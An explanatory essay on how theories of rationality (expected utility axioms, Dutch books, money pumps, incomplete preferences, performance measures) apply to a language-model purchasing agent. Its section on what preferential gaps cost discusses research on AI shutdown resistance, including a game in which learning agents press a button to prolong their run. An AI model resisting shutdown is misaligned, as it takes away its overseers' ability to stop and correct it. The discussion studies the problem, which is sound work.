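# What "rational" can mean for a computational agent that follows no explicit rules

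## The question and the terms it needs

People call beliefs, decisions and reasoning rational when they meet a standard of how one ought to think or act. Philosophers, economists and psychologists developed most theories of rationality for humans, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) then borrowed several of them to say what a well-built machine should do. Judging whether an early AI program was rational was fairly simple, because a programmer had written down the rules by which it decided. A large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, has no such list of rules. It can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and nobody can follow its calculations closely enough to say why it gave one answer and not another. Whether it is rational depends on which theory one applies and to which aspect of the model.

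### A purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer lets a language model buy its ball bearings and instructs it to order from whichever supplier serves the company best. Supplier A charges €100 a box and delivers in ten days, B charges €108 and delivers in six, and C charges €120 and delivers in two. An engineer sends the model an identical request a hundred times, and it orders from A 60 times, from B 30 times and from C 10 times.

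The arrangement is real, though the figures are invented. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which a language model weighs suppliers' prices, delivery reliability and past quality, and a person reviews the orders it drafts. Models' choices also vary between runs in experiments. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed models a mock shop page with eight products and asked them to buy one. Among these 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a particular fitness watch in 45% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it in about 25%. Part of the variation reflects the watch's position on the page, because the researchers shuffled the products between runs.

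A conventional program, by contrast, might have two written rules. The first drops every supplier that needs more than seven days, and the second orders from the cheapest one left. On every run, the program drops A, compares B's price of €108 with C's €120, and orders from B. An auditor can redo the decision by hand. If the program ordered from C, the auditor could look for the faulty line of code.

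A language model's decisions can be checked against a rule of this sort. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) does this in a test where the agent must find, among four suppliers, the cheapest one that meets a maximum delivery time. The researchers know the right answer because they set the rule. With the conventional program, the auditor can also check the decision against the rule that produced it, but nobody has such a rule available for the language model.

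### From weights to an order

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe language models as networks that learn from data instead of following programmed rules. A network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part acts on the next. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and on people's rankings of its answers. After that the weights stay fixed, so the model that buys the bearings uses the same numbers on every run.

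Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow a single step of the calculation. The model turns the text so far, here the instructions and the three quotes, into a long list of numbers. It multiplies this list by a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary, which yields one raw score per token. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

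Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose only the tokens "A", "B" and "C" matter and their scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are about 60%, 30% and 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the probabilities to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 flattens them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The model then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

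In Hydari and Iqbal's account of an agent, software reads the finished text as an action, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. When the agent is placing an order, drawing one different token can send the money to a different company and change everything the model sees afterwards.

The split of 60, 30 and 10 is one entry in the agent's policy, the complete mapping from what the agent has seen to the probabilities of its possible outputs. If B cut its price to €101, another entry would apply, perhaps with very different probabilities. Nobody can write out the whole policy. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of only twenty tokens.

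The draws are less random than they look, because they come from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine whose results follow entirely from its starting state. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the same order comes out every time if that state, the weights, the input, the settings and the numerical environment are all fixed. An operator can also set the temperature to zero, which by convention means taking the token with the highest score. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this makes the output deterministic, at least in theory.

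In practice it often does not, because computers round the results of additions, which makes the order of adding matter. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how such differences affect the output. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, the shape of the batch affects the order of the additions, and a tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal scores. Willison (2025), quoting the company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies varying server load as the main cause. When the temperature is above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the effect negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, the range in which A and B both lie. Engineers can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic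 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports repeatable output, even above temperature zero, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

### Why fixed arithmetic is not a decision rule

The model's arithmetic is an explicit rule only in the thin sense that any function from inputs to outputs is a rule of some kind. The same multiplications could be used to write a sonnet, and none of them specifies anything about price or delivery. In the conventional program, the seven-day limit is written in one place, where a manager can read it, object to it and change it to eight.

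In the shop experiments, Allouah and colleagues found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row of the page, while the official release that replaced it preferred the top row. There was no instruction about rows that anyone could correct, and explicitly telling a model to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

A model that follows no explicit rules may still have something rule-like going on inside. Millière and Buckner warn against arguing that a model does nothing but predict tokens just because it learned by predicting them. They discuss Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to "flip" a square, its next moves changed to suit the altered board. Later work suggested that the network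 had no single consistent procedure and relied on many local rules, some of which conflict. A purchasing model may contain similar regularities, but someone would have to discover them, and a buyer might not recognise them as a policy on suppliers.

### Stochastic, heuristic, opaque

A system can be stochastic, heuristic or opaque without having the other two properties, though critics of language models sometimes treat all three as one defect. A system is stochastic if the same input can lead to different outputs. It is heuristic if it uses a strategy that ignores part of the available information, and opaque if people cannot follow its steps well enough to say why it gave a particular output. The purchasing agent may well be all three.

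A program that calculates the full cost of every quote to the cent, and tosses a coin when two suppliers tie exactly, is stochastic, even though it ignores nothing and anyone can read it. The coin toss does not make it irrational. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) point out in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that the best strategy in some games is a random mixture of moves.

"Always buy from the cheapest" is a heuristic because it ignores delivery, yet it is perfectly predictable and easy to check. Heuristics can even make a system easier to understand. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite arguments to this effect for simple decision methods such as tallying, which counts the points in favour of each option without weighting them. In AI, a heuristic is often an explicit rule that an engineer derived from theory, as *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) observes, whereas psychologists usually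 mean a rule of thumb that people learned from experience.

An optimiser that plans the purchase of ten thousand parts is an example of opacity alone. It uses all the data and returns the same provably best plan each time, but it gets there through millions of steps that no person could retrace.

A remedy for one property may therefore leave the others unchanged. Fixing the random state makes the purchasing agent repeatable but no easier to understand. Asking the agent for its reasons helps less than one would hope, because a paragraph about A's low price is also an output and may or may not describe what led to the order. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but Millière and Buckner report evidence that whether this reasoning is logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct.

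### What one can call rational

People apply the word "rational" to at least four different things here, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

| What one assesses | The question in the purchasing case | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | Was Tuesday's order from C a good one? | The quotes and a standard for orders |
| The policy | Are these probabilities, on these quotes and on all others, a good way to buy? | Many runs on many inputs |
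| The process | Did the order come from a sound weighing of price against delivery? | Evidence about the model's internal steps |
| The design | Was it sensible to build or use this model, at this temperature, for this job? | The costs, the uses and the alternatives |

The verdicts on an order, the policy behind it and the process that chose it can differ. A learning program may try a supplier at random one time in ten, in case that supplier has improved. One of these random orders can be the worst available even though the policy that produced it is the best. An agent that orders from A only because A comes first on the list may place the right order by a bad process.

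In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting as buyers and sellers. The weakest models accepted "individually irrational" contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the stronger ones in at most 0.6%. In economics, the phrase usually means that a party would have done better to walk away. One can check this from the contract and the party's costs, without assuming anything about how the model reasoned. Their proposed remedy, an automatic profit check, changes the system's design but not the model.

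Researchers judge behaviour more often than reasoning, largely because behaviour is observable. In *Rethinking Rationality*, Pothos and Pleskac (2022) raise the same difficulty about dictionary definitions, which tie rationality to clear thought, something that cannot be observed. Developers of a language model can record every number in its calculation, which no psychologist can do with a person, but they may still not know how to interpret those numbers.

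### Irrational, arational, and three kinds of theory

"Not rational" can mean irrational or arational. A buyer is irrational if they want the best deal, know that seller A is cheaper than seller C and better in every other way, and still order from C. The buyer violates norms of rationality that apply to them. A toaster that burns the bread is arational, because no such norms apply to it. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* also classes the pocket calculator as arational, on the grounds that we do not care how it gets its results so long as they are correct.

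Whether the norms of rationality apply to a language model depends on what those norms govern. If they govern beliefs and intentions, the model must have some, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Millière and Buckner describe sceptics who regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error. They also describe Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's view that, because we ordinarily say a model answers questions, we are justified in crediting it with the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. If the norms govern only performance, they apply even to a chess program, and we can apply them to a language model without settling whether it has beliefs.

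Theories of rationality can also be normative, descriptive or prescriptive. A normative theory sets the standard for a good decision, a descriptive theory describes how people or machines actually decide, and a prescriptive theory offers methods that help a limited decision-maker come closer to the standard. For the purchasing agent, "order where the expected benefit is greatest" is normative, "this model favours the first supplier listed" is descriptive, and "shuffle the list, ask five times and take the majority" is prescriptive. The same theory can be used in more than one of these ways. Economists have used expected utility theory, in which the value of each possible result is multiplied by its probability and the products are added, both to predict what people choose and to say what they should choose.

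*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues that a description of how people reason becomes the norm for machines. We compare people's reasoning with an ideal that they often miss, but we want to understand machines and work with them, and a perfect reasoner would seem alien. We therefore want a machine "to reason as we do rather than as we ought". This is plausible for a system that has to hold a conversation, but much less so for one that buys bearings for a manufacturer, which has no use for a human buyer's typical mistakes. The paper sets aside AI projects that do not aim at human-like reasoning, and concedes that the evidence for people's unease at almost-human machines is inconsistent.

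### No agreed definition

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude in their survey, revised in 2025, that AI has no unified definition of a rational agent. They find no shared definition in neighbouring fields either. AI researchers look mainly to the best outcome, economists to maximising utility and philosophers to logical reasoning, while psychologists disagree among themselves. Pothos and Pleskac sort theories into those that demand consistency with a set of principles and those that ask how well an agent achieves its goals. An agent can meet the first standard without meeting the second. For example, one that ordered from C every time, whatever the quotes, would choose consistently but could still ruin the company.

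Six definitions of rationality matter most for a system like the purchasing agent. The first two are consistency among preferences and beliefs, and success by a stated measure. Under Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, an agent is rational if it searches for an option that is good enough. Under bounded optimality, it is rational if it runs the best program its machine could run. Under Gerd Gigerenzer's ecological rationality, it is rational if its strategy suits its environment. The sixth definition is the right relation among an agent's beliefs, goals and reasons, which many philosophers would say is the main thing the other five miss.

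## Rationality as consistency of preferences and beliefs

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses supplier A over B and B over C, but C over A. These choices are inconsistent, and we can see that without looking inside the model or knowing anything about ball bearings. On the coherence view, an agent is rational if its preferences are consistent with one another and so are its beliefs.

This view suits opaque systems because the agent's answers supply all the evidence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes it as a basis for evaluating and training language models. An evaluator can give a model thousands of invented choice problems and compare its answers without knowing the right answer to any of them. Theorems in decision theory show that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective would account for them all. Checking the model's answers against these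 axioms is therefore a complete test of whether such an objective could account for those answers.

The axioms also don't specify an objective. A manufacturer that cares mostly about price and a hospital that needs parts tomorrow can require their agents to satisfy the same axioms, even though the agents will buy from different suppliers.

The agent has no known feelings about suppliers, so "preference" must be defined without reference to feelings. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats preferences as dispositions to choose, so an agent prefers A to B if it would take A when offered both. An agent that samples A in 60 of 100 runs does not fit this definition neatly. Suppose, then, that the operator has made the agent repeatable, so that it always responds to the same question with the same order.

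### The four axioms

The best-known axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They apply to lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90% chance of delivery in two days and a 10% chance of delivery in ten. The notation $X \succeq Y$ means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and $X \succ Y$ means that it strictly prefers X. The lottery $pX + (1-p)Z$ yields X with probability $p$ and Z otherwise.

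| Axiom | In symbols | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$ | It can rank any two offers, or is exactly indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$ | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C |
| Continuity | If $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$ for some $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 | It will give up a certain six-day delivery to gamble on two days if the risk of ten days is small enough, and refuse if the risk is large enough |
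| Independence | If $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every Z and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 | If it prefers A to B, adding the same 10% risk of a dock strike to both does not change that |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome $\omega$ a number, its utility, such that

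$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ \ge\ \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

Here $L(\omega)$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $\omega$, so each side is an expected utility. The agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Utilities can be derived from the agent's preferences. For example, with the price held fixed, the agent might prefer delivery in two days to six, and six to ten. We can assign two days a utility of 1 and ten days a utility of 0. To find the utility of six days, we offer the agent a choice between six days for certain and a gamble between two days and ten, and vary the odds until it is indifferent. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that such a point exists. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of two days is 70%, six days has a utility of 0.7.

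The other choices now follow. Suppose one carrier offers an even chance of two days or six. Six days is as good to the agent as a 70% chance of two days and a 30% chance of ten, and independence lets us substitute one for the other. The offer is therefore as good as an 85% chance of two days and a 15% chance of ten. A rival carrier offers a 90% chance of two days and a 10% chance of ten. An agent that doesn't prefer the rival's offer violates at least one axiom.

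The agent does not need to calculate utilities in this procedure. The engineer worked out the 0.7 from the agent's choices, and the network need not contain any such number. As Bales puts it, the claim is only that the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The scale is also arbitrary. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that one can replace $u$ by $au + b$ for any positive $a$, so utilities of 20, 90 and 120 describe the same agent as 0, 0.7 and 1.

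The theorem covers preferences over every possible lottery, but an auditor has only a finite record. Andrews therefore recommends related results for finite data, such as Afriat's theorem on purchases at changing prices. In the simplest contradiction, an agent buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, and later buys the other when the first would have cost less. If the record contains no such contradiction, either between two purchases or across a longer chain of them, some utility function fits all the purchases.

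### Beliefs and the Dutch book

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but a buyer usually has to estimate them. Consistency also requires that these estimates obey the laws of probability.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to B delivering by Friday and 0.5 to B not doing so. If it bets at those odds, it will pay €0.70 for a ticket worth €1 if B delivers by Friday, and €0.50 for a ticket worth €1 if B doesn't. It has then paid €1.20, and exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so it loses €0.20 whatever B does. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

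The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a set exists if and only if no probability measure agrees with the agent's estimates. Andrews uses this to measure how incoherent a model's estimates are. If $p(E_i)$ is the model's probability for event $E_i$, the measure is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee for each unit staked:

$$L(p) = \max_{b}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\left(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega_j) - p(E_i)\right), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

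Here $b_i$ is the stake on event $E_i$, which is negative for a bet against the event. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega_j)$ is 1 if the event happens in state $\omega_j$ and 0 otherwise. For the two tickets, the bettor does best to stake half a unit against each event, which guarantees a profit of 0.10. The measure is zero exactly when the estimates are coherent.

A language model can answer as a cautious forecaster in one conversation and as a salesman in the next. Andrews therefore suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within it, since it is unclear whether estimates given in different roles should agree. The test covers only the probabilities the model states, which may differ from whatever its network represents internally. Coherent estimates can also be badly wrong. An agent that gives B a 99% chance of being on time and a 1% chance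 of being late is safe from Dutch books even if B has missed every deadline for a year.

### The money pump

The agent's preferences form a cycle, but a buyer could defend each choice in it. Suppose the agent buys from the cheaper of two suppliers unless the other is more than a week faster. It prefers A to B because B costs more and is only four days faster. It prefers B to C because C costs more still and is only four days faster than B. But C is eight days faster than A, so the agent prefers C to A. Together, these three preferences violate transitivity.

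The company holds a contract with A, and a broker offers to exchange it for one with C for 1 dollar. The agent would pay more than a dollar to have C instead of A, so it accepts. The broker then offers to replace C with B for another dollar, and B with A for a third, and the agent accepts both offers. The company now has its original contract back and is 3 dollars poorer, and the broker can repeat the offers.

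This simple version works only against an agent that considers each offer separately. An agent that knew all three offers in advance would realise that it would later swap B for A, so moving from C to B would mean ending up with A. Since it prefers C to A, it would stop at C, having paid a dollar for something it wanted. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a stricter standard, under which the argument must show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it faced. A language model that handles each offer in a fresh session, with no record of the earlier ones, is much easier to exploit.

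### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

Many writers on AI safety use the money pump to predict how advanced AI will behave. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the usual premise that others can manipulate an agent into giving up things it values for no gain if its preferences do not amount to maximising expected utility. These writers infer that highly capable agents will be expected-utility maximisers, because developers and competitors will not tolerate such losses. Levine (2026) makes the more cautious claim that competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way.

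The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports the prediction's premise that any agent which does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms with a utility function and does not involve losses. De Finetti's theorem does involve losses, but it constrains only beliefs. Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent trades, and Thornley thinks one of these is doubtful for an agent with incomplete preferences.

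Incompleteness differs from indifference. Suppose the agent prefers neither A's offer nor C's to the other. If it is indifferent, a €1 discount from A will make it prefer A's offer. If it still has no preference after the discount, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences violate completeness. It still has to order from someone, but it chooses arbitrarily. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), such gaps can arise naturally because a chooser may have no settled exchange rate between the features it cares about. The purchasing agent, for example, may have no fixed price for a day's delay.

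A trader can try to exploit the gap in the agent's preferences. The agent holds a contract with A at €100 a box and swaps it for a contract with C, since it has no preference between them. It then swaps the contract with C for one with A at €101, since it has no preference between those two either. It now pays €1 a box more for what it had at the start.

The agent's preferences permit these swaps but do not require them. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent refuses A at €101 because it has already given up A at €100, and it keeps C. This is consistent with its preferences, because it never preferred A at €101 to C. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are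 coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Yet no utility function represents this agent's preferences. C would need the same utility as A at both €100 and €101, but the agent prefers A at €100. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to such an agent. The protection requires memory, since an agent with no record of the options it turned down cannot avoid worse ones.

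### The complete class theorem

One reply to Thornley appeals to the complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies. The theorem applies to policies whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Such a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

Suppose the factory may receive a rush order, and the company scores each supplier for both cases. A scores 2 in a rush and 8 otherwise, C scores 8 in a rush and 2 otherwise, and B scores 4 either way. Neither A nor C dominates B, because B does better than A in a rush and better than C without one. But tossing a coin between A and C gives an average of 5 in both cases, which dominates B. B is also never the best choice, whatever the probability of a rush, because the company should choose C when a rush is likely and A when it is unlikely.

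Thornley answers that the theorem assumes completeness. The company could score the suppliers only because it could place every result on a single scale, and the proof represents each policy as a list of such scores. An agent with preferential gaps has no such scale, so the proof does not apply to it.

Defenders of the reply have tried to establish completeness with another money pump. They argue that if an agent has no preference between two contracts, a trader can swap them in whichever direction he likes and the agent has no reason to object, but Thornley's policy gives the agent a reason. They also object that avoiding dominated strategies by lacking preferences is too easy, since even a rock can do it. Thornley responds that a rock can be represented as indifferent among all options, which would make its preferences complete. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still have many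 strict preferences and pursue them with any degree of skill.

Thornley is right about what the theorems prove, but capable agents might still have a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that they do. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

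John and David would do better to sign a contract in advance, under which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell infer that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to complete them. They present the argument as informal, and concede that it is odd for John and David to plan ahead when signing the contract but not when trading.

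*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with formal proofs about an agent that always plans ahead. At each point the agent considers the plans its preferences allow and picks one that none of the others dominated at an earlier point. Under fairly general conditions, including uncertainty, this agent avoids dominated plans, and it need not start to behave as if its preferences were complete. The paper compares it to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule still does not prefer hay to water.

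The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the pizza contract helps people who trade one offer at a time, while the proofs are about an agent that compares whole plans. Some critics argue instead that an agent with complete preferences would be simpler and just as capable. That may be a good reason to expect complete preferences in practice, but it does not supply the missing theorem.

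### What gaps cost

Thornley sees a practical use for gaps in an agent's preferences, since an agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter run might not resist when people switch it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the loss of performance, without disputing the theorems. He describes a small game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two moves to five. An ordinary learning agent tends to press the button if that lets it collect more. Researchers can train an agent to randomise between the short and the long game, but it keeps doing so however many coins the long game offers. Its owner may lose a great deal as a result, even though the agent loses nothing by its own preferences.

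*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) bases its case for incomplete preferences on human preferences. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer without letting them say that the two are incomparable. The data then look complete even where people's values conflict and they have no ranking to report.

Incomplete preferences also leave it unclear how to choose under risk. Suppose a coin toss decides the supplier. In the first deal, heads gives A at €99 and tails gives C at €119. In the second, heads gives C at €120 and tails gives A at €100. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two results. But the first deal offers the same even chance of A or C, each €1 cheaper. These two ways of comparing the deals can conflict only when preferences are incomplete. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete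 Preferences* argues that the agent must prefer the first deal, against a rival principle that permits either.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that Suzumura consistency is enough for rationality, even without completeness or full transitivity. Suzumura consistency forbids any cycle of preferences that includes a strict preference. The purchasing agent's original cycle violates even this weaker condition.

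### Would an AI system avoid exploitation?

Bales asks whether advanced AI would satisfy the axioms even if violating them made it exploitable. He finds no argument that violating continuity would make an agent exploitable. An agent that regards some disaster as infinitely bad might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it and another penny to remove a 0.01% risk. That may be extravagant, but it does not guarantee a loss. On completeness, Bales suspects that Thornley is wrong when the aim is only to model behaviour, though he does not argue this in detail.

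His main objection is that the benefits of immunity to money pumps may not outweigh the drawbacks. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Such boards survive, presumably because few people can exploit them or because voting has other advantages.

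The broker could money-pump the purchasing agent only if it knew the agent's preferences and could supply all three contracts. Sending the agent a false invoice would be easier, and consistent preferences don't protect against fraud. Choosing exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, over finely described outcomes, is also computationally intractable, and developers could put the effort they would use to make the agent consistent into teaching it to recognise a bad deal.

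Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation pushes AI systems towards approximate expected-utility maximisation, particularly in situations that they meet often and in which someone might actually exploit them. This conclusion is much weaker than the original prediction. We can also infer little from it unless we limit what the utility function may contain, because otherwise every policy maximises some utility function.

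An agent that satisfies every axiom can still be a terrible buyer, like the one that orders from C regardless of the quotes. The objective behind its choices may itself be bad, as Andrews stresses. To say what is wrong with such an agent, the manufacturer needs a standard that does not come from the agent's own preferences.

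## Rationality as success by a stated measure

In AI, the usual standard of rationality comes from outside the agent. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, begin with the idea that the right action is the one that will make the agent most successful. This leaves open how and when to evaluate success, so they add a performance measure, a standard that someone other than the agent fixes. On the definition that became standard, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected performance, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge it started with:

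$$a^* \in \arg\max_a \sum_r P(r \mid a, e, k)\, M(r)$$

Here $e$ is what the agent has perceived, $k$ is its prior knowledge, $r$ ranges over the possible results of action $a$, and $M$ is the performance measure. The formula has the same form as expected utility. But von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from the agent's own choices, whereas the manufacturer can write down $M$ before the purchasing agent makes any choices.

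### Good bets that lose

Suppose the factory needs 100 boxes of bearings and has enough bearings left for eight days. If it runs out, the production line stops, which costs €5,000. The manufacturer measures success by total cost, including the cost of any stoppage. A takes ten days to deliver, so the line will stop unless production slows down, which has a 20% chance of happening. B normally takes six days, but 5% of its deliveries arrive too late. C always delivers in time.

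| Supplier | Price of 100 boxes | Chance that the line stops | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10,000 | 80% | €14,000 |
| B | €10,800 | 5% | €11,050 |
| C | €12,000 | 0% | €12,000 |

B is the rational choice, even if it turns out to be late and the order costs €15,800, because the agent could not have foreseen the delay. Ordering from A would not be rational, even if production slows and the order costs only €10,000, the lowest possible cost. *Intelligent Agents* (2023), a set of notes on the textbook chapter, describes rationality as maximising expected performance and perfection as maximising actual performance.

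The definition suits opaque systems because it concerns what they do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe how Russell and Norvig separate reasoning from behaviour, and human standards from ideal ones. Russell and Norvig's rational agent meets an ideal standard of behaviour. It may do so by correct inference, but a learned habit that leads to the same orders is just as good.

The manufacturer can also score the whole policy. An agent that orders from A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has an expected cost of €12,915 per order, €1,865 more than if it always ordered from B. At a temperature of zero, it would always order from A, and its expected cost would be €14,000.

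Sometimes the best action is to find out more. Suppose a €10 phone call would reveal for certain whether B will be late. The agent could then order from B if B will be on time and from C if not, at an expected cost of €10,870. This is €180 less than ordering from B without calling, so a rational agent that can make the call will do so.

When the agent is a language model, it can be hard to determine what it "knows". Suppose its training data included a report that B's warehouse had flooded. The model mentions the flood when someone asks about the warehouse, but ignores it when placing an order with B. The order may have been irrational if the model knew about the flood, but was merely unlucky if it didn't. The definition does not determine which is right. The 5% in the table comes from the manufacturer's records, so calculating expected success also requires deciding which evidence to count.

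### Optimised or optimising

A system can do well by a measure without pursuing it. Engineers may use an optimisation program to shape an aircraft wing, but the wing itself does not optimise anything. A short program that calculates each supplier's expected cost and picks the lowest does optimise whenever it runs, even though nobody optimised the program itself. Training optimises a language model's weights, but this alone does not show that the model compares costs when it orders bearings.

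In *The Rationality of the Language Machines*, Ben Recht (2026) argues that developers used mathematical rationality to build an irrational technology. He uses "mathematical rationality" to mean turning decisions into quantities that one can measure and optimise. Training a model to predict text is an optimisation problem, and developers then tune the model to users' preferences and track its progress by average benchmark scores.

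The finished model communicates in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, and makes mistakes that Recht calls "perplexing" and not even logical. Programmers end up writing it kind and encouraging instructions. Most people who use a model to make decisions treat it as a consultant rather than asking it to write an optimisation program. Recht thinks that running a business on its advice is closer to using a magic eight ball than to solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a precise mathematical form.

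Recht also acknowledges that models can optimise when they have the right tools. He has found them better at speeding up code than any automatic tuning tool he has tried, and says they can easily write a program that makes decisions by Bayesian rational choice. Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* quotes a passage from his book *The Irrational Decision* (2026), where he writes that mathematical rationality suits only some kinds of problem but has "sweet spots". Choosing among three suppliers with known prices and delays is probably one of them.

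Recht relies mostly on his own experience and on examples, and does not measure how well people decide after consulting a model. His argument also concerns how a model arrives at its advice, which does not matter on Russell and Norvig's definition if the resulting decisions are good. But he is right that an agent's having been optimised does not show that it optimises. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make the related claim that language models look irrational because people judge them by measures other than their training goals. A model that predicts text well should predict a careless order after a series of careless emails, which counts as success by the training measure but failure by the manufacturer's.

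### Traders that bid at random

The economics experiment in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) shows how well agents can do without optimising. Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in a double auction with programs that named random prices. In a double auction, buyers make bids, sellers make offers, and a trade takes place when a bid and an offer meet. Each buyer knew only what the goods were worth to it, and each seller knew only its own costs.

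*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes how Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader, in markets of twelve traders each, under five patterns of supply and demand. In some markets, the traders were business students. In others, they were programs that named random whole-number prices between 1 and 200, even if the resulting trade would lose money. In the rest, they were programs that also named prices at random but could not name one at which they would make a loss. None of the programs learned or remembered anything.

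Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, which is the total gain from all trades divided by the largest possible gain. Ladley reports that the students and the programs with the no-loss limit both reached about 99%, while the unconstrained programs reached around 90% or less. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the strategy with the no-loss limit took one line of code. The result surprised him and Gode so much that they spent months looking for errors in their software. They found many errors, but none changed the result.

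Gode and Sunder attributed the efficiency largely to the structure of the auction. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, shows what the auction contributes with an example. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible total gain is 15, which the traders achieve if sellers supply the three most valued units at the three lowest costs. But if the unit valued at 10 is supplied at a cost of 9, the unit valued at 8 at a cost of 7, and so on, the total gain is only 5, an efficiency of 33%, even though nobody makes a loss.

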